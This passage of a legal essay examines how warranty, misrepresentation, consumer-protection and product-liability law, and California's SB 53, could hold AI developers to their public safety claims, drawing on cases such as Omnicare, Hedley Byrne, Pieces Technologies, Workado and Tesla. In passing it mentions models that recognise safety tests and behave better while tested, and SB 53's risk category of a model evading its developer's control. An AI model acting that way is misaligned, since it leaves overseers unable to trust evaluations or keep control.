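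Finally, they tried to limit the warranty with a disclaimer, a contract term by which a seller refuses or limits responsibility for what the product does. The only disclaimer they could point to was a drawing of a golfer using the Gizmo correctly. The court held that a seller who wants to limit a warranty must use words that clearly put a particular risk on the buyer. If a disclaimer conflicts with an express warranty, the warranty prevails unless the parties have clearly agreed otherwise.

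Fred won on every ground, including express warranty, although his mother had bought the Gizmo. The court didn't have to decide whether the code still requires reliance, because Fred had read the safety claim and found it impressive. Justice Clark agreed about the express warranty and thought the court should have stopped there.

Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as "safe for general use" is closer to the Gizmo's label than to the line about Jack Nicklaus. General users include careless people, just as the Gizmo's users included bad golfers. Anthropic could reply that, unlike the Gizmo's label, its post included a qualification, since it called complete prevention of universal jailbreaks "likely impossible". That seems a good answer to a customer who complains about a determined attacker, but it is a poor one to a customer who asked an ordinary question about a rash and got dangerous advice.

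### Innocent misstatements and injured strangers

Fred's claim for false representation rested on section 402B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law. Under this rule, a seller that publicly misstates an important fact about a product is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement. The seller is liable even if it made the misstatement innocently, and even if the consumer did not buy the product.

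Section 402B reaches people who have no contract but is otherwise narrower than warranty. It covers only physical harm, so a hospital that only loses money on an unsafe model can't recover under it. It also requires justifiable reliance and doesn't cover opinions. The Supreme Court of California noted that even an opinion can become a warranty under the code if it is part of the basis of the bargain.

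The patient who had never heard of the developer might still have a claim. Under the Restatement's commentary, the person who relied on the seller's statement can be the one who bought the product and passed it on. In its example, a husband buys a car because of what the seller said about the brakes, and lets his wife drive it. She can claim even though she never learns what the seller said. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters is in roughly the husband's position. A court would still have to read "consumer" broadly enough to include someone who only received the letter.

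### Reassurance and guarantees

Courts are less willing to hold doctors to their assurances than they are to hold manufacturers to theirs. In *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929), a surgeon about to operate on a boy's scarred hand estimated that the boy would be in hospital for three or four days and would soon be back at work. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire treated this as a prediction, which created no obligation when it proved wrong. But the surgeon had also guaranteed "a hundred per cent perfect hand", and there was evidence that he had pressed the family for a chance to try skin grafting. The court held that a jury could reasonably find that this guarantee formed a contract. It measured the boy's loss as the difference between the value of a perfect hand and the value of the hand he was left with.

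*Sullivan v. O'Connor* (1973) concerned an entertainer whose surgeon had promised to improve the look of her nose. After three operations it looked worse. The jury cleared the surgeon of negligence but found that he had broken his promise, and the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the jury's award of damages. But the court warned that patients can interpret a doctor's optimistic opinions as promises, and that juries should ask for clear proof. It was also uneasy about making doctors pay the full value of a promised result, and leaned towards compensating the patient for what she had spent and suffered because she relied on the promise.

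The two measures can produce very different awards. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 for a model that would have been worth $250,000 if it had been as safe as the developer said. The hospital spends another $30,000 reorganizing its wards, then finds that the model is too dangerous to use. Under the measure in *Hawkins*, the developer owes $250,000. If the hospital can recover only what it lost by relying on the assurance, the developer owes $130,000. Warranty law normally starts from the *Hawkins* measure.

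Like a doctor, a developer can't fully control the outcome. But reassurance may benefit a patient, and it doesn't benefit a hospital buying software. A developer also sells the same model to thousands of customers and can test it thoroughly first. Courts therefore have less reason to be lenient with developers than with doctors, though they could still use the distinction in *Hawkins* between an estimate and a promise. "We expect dosing errors to be very rare" is an estimate, like the surgeon's statement that the patient would spend a few days in hospital. "This model will not make dosing errors" is a promise, like the surgeon's guarantee of a perfect hand.

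### Are hosted models goods?

Section 2-313 applies to goods, which the code defines roughly as movable things. Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude usually sends requests to the developer's computers without ever receiving a copy of the model. American courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but access to hosted software looks more like a service. When a contract combines goods and services, courts commonly ask which part predominates.

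In comments reproduced by the Hawaii State Legislature, the code's drafters explain that warranties need not be confined to sales, and they invite courts to extend them to other dealings, such as rentals. Injury law has moved a little in the same direction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. But a court could call an app a product in injury law and still refuse to call it goods under the code. A customer the code doesn't cover can sue for breach of an ordinary promise, but loses the presumption that whatever the seller said about the product is part of the deal.

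### What the terms of service take back

The contracts are far less reassuring than the launch posts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, offer its services "as is" and disclaim all warranties, express or implied. Users agree that they use its outputs at their "sole risk". OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the last twelve months' fees for the service, whichever is greater.

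Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also provide the product "as is". Anthropic warrants to its business customers only that it has authority to enter the agreement and that doing so won't violate its corporate rules. The terms cap most damages at the previous twelve months' fees and exclude lost profits and other knock-on losses. They do make one promise from the Fable 5 launch post contractually binding, by barring Anthropic from training models on business customers' content.

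A customer can read on one page that a model is safe for general use and on another that it comes "without warranty of any kind". If a court treated the safety statement as an express warranty, *Hauter* suggests that it would prevail over the disclaimer. The code's drafters likewise thought that a clause disclaiming "all warranties, express or implied" couldn't cancel the seller's description of the goods. They found it unlikely that anyone means to pay a real price for a "pseudo-obligation".

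But the Hauters had not agreed to any written contract. When the parties have a written agreement that they intend to be complete, the parol evidence rule generally stops them from adding earlier promises to it. The code's protection of express warranties is subject to that rule. OpenAI's terms include a clause making them the entire agreement. Anthropic's have a similar clause, which names its usage policy and pricing page as part of the agreement but not its system cards. These clauses are probably a better defence for the developers than the disclaimers in capital letters, especially against a hospital with its own lawyers. They are weaker against assurances that a developer gives after the customer signs up, although Anthropic's terms also require most amendments to be in writing and signed by both parties.

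The caps matter even if the customer wins. Suppose the hospital pays Anthropic $50,000 a year and has to pay an injured patient $2 million. If the cap holds, the hospital can recover at most $50,000, or 2.5% of its loss. With a 2% chance of failure, the developer's expected liability under the contract is at most $1,000, instead of $40,000 without the cap, so the developer has much less reason to check its claim before making it.

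The caps may not always apply. The code presumes it unconscionable for a seller to limit damages for personal injuries from consumer goods, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its terms may not apply in some places. The patient also has not agreed to the hospital's contract, so the patient is less bound by its terms than the hospital is, but has more trouble showing that anyone gave them an assurance.

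A specific instruction may protect a developer better than a general disclaimer. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify the product's information and not to rely "primarily or solely" on its output when making decisions about a patient. A hospital that dropped its second nurse under those terms would have ignored a plain warning about the risk that materialized. Fred Hauter, by contrast, had used the Gizmo exactly as instructed.

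### Risks that developers and insurers accept

Developers do accept liability for some failures. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic will defend business customers against claims that their paid use of Claude, or its outputs, violates someone's intellectual property rights, and will pay any resulting judgment. This is an indemnity, a promise to cover another person's loss. The customer doesn't have to prove that Anthropic was careless, and the twelve-month cap doesn't apply. The indemnity excludes some cases, such as when the customer modified the output or should have known that the use was infringing.

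So Anthropic will cover a copyright judgment of any size, but will cover the cost of a patient's injury only up to a year's fees. One explanation is that business customers worried about copyright early on and had the bargaining power to demand protection. Developers can also manage copyright risk, because they choose the training data and control the legal defence, whereas they know much less about what a hospital will do with a discharge letter. These copyright indemnities also have gaps. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in October 2026 that OpenAI's indemnity would not cover its new voice-generation feature.

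A developer can also back a claim with insurance. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has insured performance guarantees for AI under the name aiSure. A developer might guarantee that its fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and agree to pay a customer $1 million if it falls short over a year. The insurer examines the system and estimates the chance of failure. If the estimate is 3%, the expected payout is $30,000, and the premium will be somewhat higher. The price of the assurance therefore depends on a forecast made by an outsider with money at stake. A developer's willingness to buy such cover may also signal quality.

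A warranty works best when failures are frequent enough to count and small enough to pay for. Insurers have little data for pricing a guarantee that a model will never help anyone build a biological weapon, and no insurer could cover the worst case. Ordinary liability insurance may not cover a guarantee either. After *Hawkins*, the surgeon tried to recover his loss from his malpractice insurer, and a federal court held that the policy covered professional mistakes but not a special guarantee of success. A developer should therefore check whether its policy covers guaranteed results before it offers them.

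### The European directive

In the European Union, a public safety claim can affect a developer's liability without becoming a warranty. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless.

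The European Union's product liability directive (2024) avoids the American argument over whether software counts as a good by treating it as a product. Its preamble includes AI systems accessed through the cloud but excludes information. If a chatbot states the wrong dose of a drug, courts may therefore have to decide whether the software malfunctioned or the information was just bad.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product is presented, along with its design, its foreseeable uses and other circumstances. A developer that presents its model as safe for general use probably raises the standard the model has to meet. But if that claim is false and the model is still as safe as the public is entitled to expect, the developer is not liable under the directive. Warnings don't simply lower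 the standard, because the preamble rules out escaping liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

These rules suit the patient much better than the hospital. Only natural persons can claim. They can claim for death, physical or medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property that they don't use only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. The patient can claim without having a contract with the developer or having heard its assurance, and a contract can't limit the developer's liability to the patient. The hospital has to rely on its contract or on national warranty law, which the directive leaves in place.

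Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can make this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product is defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

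Developers also have a defence that they would not have under an express warranty. They can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. A company might be able to use this defence if its model fails in a way that no known test could have revealed, but it can't if it merely skipped a test. However, under the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will often have to reconcile this principle with the defence in cases about frontier models. Member states may also remove the defence in some circumstances.

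Models already on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them. Unless a product safety rule sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee. This test could be awkward to apply to Anthropic's cut to Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026, because the cut may have increased the risk somewhat, but Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to make it.

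Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and several will be late. Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and found drafts in twelve other countries. Baird (2026) listed France and Ireland among seven that had not published a draft by September. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Austria and Bulgaria have since published drafts, but by late November neither draft had gone to parliament. Bulgaria's would apply to products marketed after 8 December even if parliament passes it late. Until a country writes the directive into its law, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone.

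The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing such rules back.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, would make express warranties reach much further. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. BillTrack50 lists no action since the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee that day, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

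The bill defines an express warranty as any "material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" about an AI system. A claimant would have to show that the developer made such a statement, that the system didn't conform to it, and that this failure caused the harm. They would not need to have bought anything or to show that the statement was part of a bargain. Because the bill covers AI systems directly, it would not matter whether a hosted model counts as goods. Harm would include financial loss and serious emotional distress as well as physical injury. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive these rights or to limit their liability unreasonably.

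Under this bill, the hospital and the patient could both sue over the claim "This model is safe to deploy". The patient would have to show that the model was unsafe and that this caused the injury, but not that anyone had relied on the developer's words. This departs sharply from the idea that a speaker has an obligation to the people it invited to rely on it. The wording of the claim would still matter, because if a developer had said only that the risk was "low, but still not negligible", one injury would not show that the system had failed to conform to the claim.

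The bill would also let people sue over harm that occurred before its enactment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. A developer might then owe damages to a stranger over a launch post from 2024, although neither could have known at the time that the post carried that obligation. If giving an assurance means choosing to take on an obligation, this liability is easier to defend as a rule about who should pay for injuries than as a warranty.

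## Misleading claims: answering for honesty and evidence

AI developers rarely offer warranties, but they make safety claims all the time, often hedged with phrases such as "we believe". The law of misleading statements applies to both hedged and unhedged claims. It holds speakers responsible for the basis of their claims and the impression those claims leave, without requiring them to guarantee a result.

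### What "we believe" tells an investor

The leading US case on statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes and sold shares to the public. In its registration statement, the disclosure document that US law requires for such a sale, it said it believed its dealings with drug companies were lawful. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued the company.

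Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for any untrue statement of an important fact in a registration statement, even if the mistake was innocent. The company is also liable if leaving out facts makes its statements misleading. The funds argued, without accusing Omnicare of lying, that "we believe we are following the law" means "we are following the law", which they said was false.

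The Court disagreed. It imagined a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, not knowing that a competitor released a sharper one last month. Her statement is untrue if she presents it as fact, but if she says "I believe", she has told the truth about her belief and admitted that she might be wrong.

But the Court held that an opinion can still make a company liable in three situations:

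1. The speaker doesn't actually hold the opinion.
2. The opinion contains a statement of fact, and that fact is false.
3. The speaker leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from the statement.

The first rule has an odd exception. If the executive thinks she is lying about her televisions but they turn out to be the sharpest, she isn't liable under Section 11.

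The third rule matters most in practice. Someone who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" in a formal document expects the company to have made a serious legal inquiry. A company that never asked a lawyer, or that ignored its lawyers' advice, misleads that reader even if its belief is sincere. But the company doesn't have to mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer didn't, the company can leave out the junior lawyer's objection, even if it later proves to be right. The funds alleged that Omnicare had left out something more serious, a lawyer's warning that one of its contracts carried a "heightened risk" under the kickback laws. The Court sent the case back so that lower courts could consider that omission.

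Justice Scalia agreed with the first two rules but thought the third went too far. In his view, people who rely on an expert expect the expert to have investigated as much as the expert considers adequate, not as much as they would themselves. If the speaker and listener honestly disagreed about how much was enough, he would have held the speaker liable only if the speaker knew of the misunderstanding and intended it. This objection has some force for AI, because specialists disagree about how much testing a model needs and most readers don't know.

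The majority replied that Section 11 doesn't depend on intent, and that a company knows things about its business that outsiders can't find out. It cited an English case from 1884, *Smith v. Land and House Property Corp.*, in which a hotel's seller described its tenant as "most desirable" although the tenant was behind with the rent. Lord Justice Bowen held that when one side knows the facts best, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. An AI developer has an even greater advantage over outsiders than the hotel seller had, since nobody else can see the model's training or most of its test results.

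### Three tests for a safety opinion

Suppose a developer writes, "We believe this model does not pose a significant risk."

Under the first test, the statement is false if the developer doesn't believe it. This would be hard to prove about a company, and the vagueness of "significant" makes it harder. An executive who privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% might sincerely call that insignificant. It would be much better evidence if the same executive had written, "this is a significant risk, but we have to ship on Tuesday."

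The developer's belief is the only fact in the sentence to which the second test could apply. But developers usually add a reason. If the developer writes, "We believe this model does not pose a significant risk because outside experts tested it for 1,000 hours," it also makes a statement of fact about the testing. If the experts tested the model for only 300 hours, that statement is false, however sincerely the developer believes that the model is safe.

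The third test covers the most cases. A reasonable reader would expect the developer to have tested this model for severe risks, with roughly the safeguards it has at launch. The developer would mislead the reader if it had tested only an earlier version and didn't say so. It would also mislead the reader if its own biosecurity team had concluded that the risk was significant, or if a government testing body had told it so. One sceptical tester out of seven probably wouldn't make the assurance misleading, unless that tester was the only one with expertise in virology.

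Some omissions are harder to classify. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. If a developer found signs of this in a third of its safety tests, a specialist would certainly want to know. An ordinary reader might never have thought about it, but would still assume that the tests showed how the model normally behaves. The developer should disclose this finding because it affects the basis of the opinion and is not just one more fact against it.

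A developer can protect itself by explaining the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. System cards often do both, sometimes over hundreds of pages. Under *Omnicare*, a court must read a statement together with the hedges and conflicting information around it, so the same assurance is riskier in a launch post or an interview, where it appears without them.

A more precise opinion implies that the speaker did more work to reach it. The Court thought that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more detailed investigation than "I believe we have enough supply on hand". By the same reasoning, readers of "We are 95% confident that this model does not pose a significant risk" would infer that somebody had calculated the 95%. If the developer chose the number because it sounded about right, the claim that it misled readers would be stronger than if it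 had said only "we believe".

Section 11 protects people who buy shares and covers only the registration statement, so a hospital can't use it to sue over a system card. Courts have also used *Omnicare* in fraud cases under Section 10 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers a company's other public statements. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* treats this as an awkward fit, partly because investors in fraud cases must prove intent or recklessness. The reasoning about opinions in *Omnicare* is more widely useful because the Court took much of it from the general law of misrepresentation.

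### Careless answers

*Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, is a better model for a hospital that relied on a careless answer. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to run up large bills on behalf of a client called Easipower. It asked Easipower's bankers, Heller, through its own bank, whether the client could pay. Heller replied "without responsibility" that Easipower was considered good for its ordinary business engagements. Easipower collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000.

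The agency had no contract with Heller and didn't allege fraud. The judges held that someone who gives information or advice can still owe a duty of care if they take responsibility for it and know, or ought to know, that the other person will rely on it. Lord Reid explained that a person asked such a question can stay silent, answer with a clear warning that they accept no responsibility, or simply answer, in which case they accept some responsibility for taking care. Heller had given the warning, so the agency lost.

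The hospital might email a developer to ask whether its model can draft discharge letters without a second nurse checking the doses. If the developer replies "Yes, that's fine", it knows who is relying on the answer and for what purpose. If nobody at the developer had looked at how the model handles doses, the hospital would have a strong claim in English law. It would normally recover what it lost by relying on the answer, not the value of the safe model it had hoped for. In the earlier example, that is $130,000 rather than $250,000.

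The hospital would have a much weaker claim if it had only read a system card. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the published accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. The auditors had prepared the accounts for a different purpose, and such a duty might have made them liable to an unlimited number of strangers. Anyone can likewise use a system card for any purpose. A developer could also point to its terms of service as a disclaimer like the "without responsibility" one in *Hedley Byrne*, although English legislation passed since that case usually requires such disclaimers to be reasonable.

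California's civil code has a similar effect. Its definition of deceit includes asserting something untrue as a fact without reasonable grounds for believing it. A developer that had reasonable grounds for its claim but was wrong has not committed this kind of deceit.

### Evidence before the claim

Investors and hospitals can act only after they have lost something, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act before anyone has. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. Consumers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the advertiser had no such basis. An advertiser without one therefore breaks the law as soon as it publishes the claim.

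A developer could break this rule even if its claim is true. If it advertises, without testing, that its model catches 99% of dangerous doses, a later study confirming that figure doesn't excuse it, though the FTC might decide that the case isn't worth bringing. Under warranty law, liability depends instead on whether the claim is true, so a seller is liable for a false claim even after years of careful testing, but not for a guess that turns out to be right.

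The FTC decides how much evidence an advertiser needs for a claim by considering the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable. A developer should need a lot of evidence for a claim about doses, because a mistaken claim could kill someone and the developer can cheaply run thousands of test prescriptions through a model. An advertiser that cites evidence, as in "tests prove", must have at least the evidence it cites.

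The standard for safety claims is stricter. Under the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, anyone who advertises a product's safety features needs scientific evidence that qualified people produced using methods generally accepted in their profession as accurate and reliable. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that receives this notice and then knowingly does what the notice prohibits.

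This standard is awkward for AI because specialists have no generally accepted method for showing that a model has no hidden aims, although they broadly agree on how to measure whether it refuses a list of dangerous requests. Read strictly, the notice would stop a developer from advertising "no hidden aims", even if its researchers had used the best methods available. The developer could still advertise what it had found, for example that a particular set of tests turned up no sign of hidden aims. That is probably the right result, because the developer can support only the narrower claim.

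"Safe for children" is another claim that needs the right kind of evidence. If a developer tested its chatbot only in ten-minute conversations with adults pretending to be teenagers, it would lack evidence about real teenagers who talk to it for hours every night. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for whatever people could reasonably take an advertisement to mean, so an app store listing with cartoon characters and a low age rating might make the claim without using the words. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It was gathering information and had not accused any of them of making a misleading claim.

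### Pieces Technologies

In 2024 Texas settled a case with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas AI company, over its claimed error rates. Pieces sells software that drafts clinical summaries for hospital staff from patients' records. The Texas Attorney General found that at least four major hospitals in the state were sending Pieces patient data in real time. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), the company's website advertised error rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. Hallucinations are false or misleading statements that an AI system presents as true.

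The two figures are equal, and neither means much without a definition. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, 1 in 100,000 would allow about 54 summaries with a severe hallucination. If it is per sentence, and each summary has twenty sentences, it would allow about 1,080 severe hallucinations. A hospital would also want to know who decides whether a hallucination is "severe" and how many summaries were checked.

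The attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and that Pieces might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court decided who was right. Paxton's allegation was also cautious, and he did not specify whether the real rate was slightly higher than advertised or a hundred times higher.

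Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) pointed out that the state could have sought up to $10,000 per violation. But Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces paid no fine and stressed that this was not a financial settlement. Pieces signed what Texas calls an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company promises to follow certain rules without admitting that it broke the law. If the company later breaks the promise, Texas law treats this as initial evidence of a violation, which the company has to rebut. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can cancel it after one.

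Most of the settlement's rules are about how Pieces explains its numbers. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that Pieces must clearly and conspicuously define any metric it uses in its advertising. Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains. Pieces also agreed to make sure that hospital staff know how far to rely on its products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

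These duties resemble the third test in *Omnicare* because they require Pieces to give readers the facts behind its claims. They don't require it to achieve any particular error rate. If a hospital learned from the new disclosures that the software made ten times as many severe errors as the hospital had assumed, it could bring back a human checker, but it would have no legal claim under the agreement for the errors already in its records.

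### Workado

The FTC had firmer evidence against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed that the tool was more than 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing. In tests, it was right about 53% of the time on AI-generated text that wasn't academic.

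A customer who checked 100 AI-written blog posts would have expected Workado's tool to get about two wrong, but it would have got about 47 wrong. An FTC official said the product did "no better than a coin toss". The tool might well have performed much better on student essays, but Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy, and the company had told them that its accuracy figure covered all types of text.

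Safety claims can fail in the same way. A developer might find that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests when they arrive one at a time in English, then advertise that figure for a product that people use in forty languages and leave running for hours on their computers. Even if the test were excellent and the figure accurate, the developer would have no evidence for the claim it was making.

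Workado settled, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for several years. The version the FTC proposed in April also required Workado to describe its evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim, and was to last twenty years. That version did not require Workado to pay anything.

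### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Pieces and Workado advertised numbers, but a company can also mislead people with a name. From May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that help a driver steer and brake. Its website also said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in November 2023. The main evidence in the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) is that cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla published the advertisements and still couldn't in December 2025.

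According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla said in its defence that it had repeatedly told drivers they had to supervise the car. It also argued that "capability" referred to the future, meaning that the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates.

The second defence treats a claim about the car as a forecast about Tesla's software. Read that way, the name was not yet false in 2021 and might never be, since Tesla had set no date. But car buyers want to know what a car does now, and "Full Self-Driving Capability" is a strange name for something the car can't do. The first defence is better, because under *Omnicare* a reader is supposed to consider the surrounding text. Still, a warning that the driver must always pay attention contradicts "Full Self-Driving" rather than qualifying it, much as a drawing of a good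 golf shot failed to qualify "Completely Safe".

After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

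Tesla is still contesting the finding. In February 2026 it asked a Los Angeles court to set the decision aside, saying that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla also argues that the DMV never proved the names had misled consumers. If Tesla wins on that point, California regulators may have to produce surveys or witnesses rather than just compare a name with what the product does.

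Tesla's customers have had more trouble than the DMV. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that in 2026 a federal appeals court stopped a group of them from suing together, because nothing proved that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website. They have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. An AI developer's customers could easily have the same problem, since one might have read the launch post, another a summary on social media, and a third nothing. They would find it easier to sue together over a product's name, which everyone sees, than over a sentence on page 90 of a system card.

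### When a well-founded claim proves false

Suppose the developer does everything right. It tests the model on 50,000 discharge letters, has independent pharmacists check the doses, publishes its method and results, and then tells the hospital, "We believe this model is safe to deploy." A month later the model misreads an unusual abbreviation and a patient gets ten times the correct dose.

None of the arguments in this area of law would help the hospital. The developer was sincere, got its facts right and explained its basis, so its opinion passes all three *Omnicare* tests. It took care, so it isn't liable for negligent misstatement. It also had its evidence before it made the claim, as the FTC requires. The FTC can separately charge that a claim is false, and honesty is no defence to that charge, but an order about future advertising wouldn't pay for the patient's treatment. To make the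 developer bear the loss, the hospital needs a warranty or some other promise. The patient would have to rely on the law of defective products or negligence.

If developers were liable for every honest mistake, they could avoid liability by publishing less. The Supreme Court thought that its rule in *Omnicare* wouldn't silence companies, because they want to sell things and can always explain the basis of an opinion. But that explanation wouldn't protect a developer that had to pay whenever a well-founded opinion proved wrong.

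But the developer's position changes when it hears about the patient. One misread abbreviation in 50,000 letters may be consistent with "safe to deploy". If five more hospitals report the same error and the developer leaves that claim on its website, it can no longer rely on the tests it ran before launch, because it now knows about an important problem that those tests missed.

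## Safety policies that the law requires developers to follow

The law of misleading statements applies only to what a company chooses to say, so a developer can avoid much of it by saying little. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, partly closes this gap by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

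### What SB 53 requires

The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Only "large frontier developers" must have one. A developer qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would have no duties under the act. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

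The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A dosing error by a hospital's model is therefore outside the act, even if it poisons 51 patients at once, because it involves none of these.

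The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside testers, and the risks of using its models internally. The act doesn't set the thresholds or require the developer to stop at any of them, but the developer must comply with whatever it writes in the framework. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

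The act prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief isn't enough without a sensible basis. This is close to the Supreme Court's treatment of opinions in *Omnicare*.

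The good-faith exception covers a developer's statements but not its duty to follow its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to allow four weeks of outside testing for biological risk. Its staff misread the calendar, the testers stop after three weeks, and the developer states in good faith in its system card that it followed the framework. The exception might excuse that statement, but not the missing week of testing. SB 53 makes developers responsible for taking care in what they say and for doing what they promise in their frameworks, but not for whether their models are safe.

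Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and the act doesn't define what counts as one violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher notes that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. A $1 million penalty is the same share of that valuation as $1 is of $730,000.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty under SB 53. A university that dropped its own biology filter because it relied on a developer's framework would have no claim under the law. Employees who work on severe risks can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a violation. This protection matters because they may be the only people who know that testing was cut short.

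### Which document is binding

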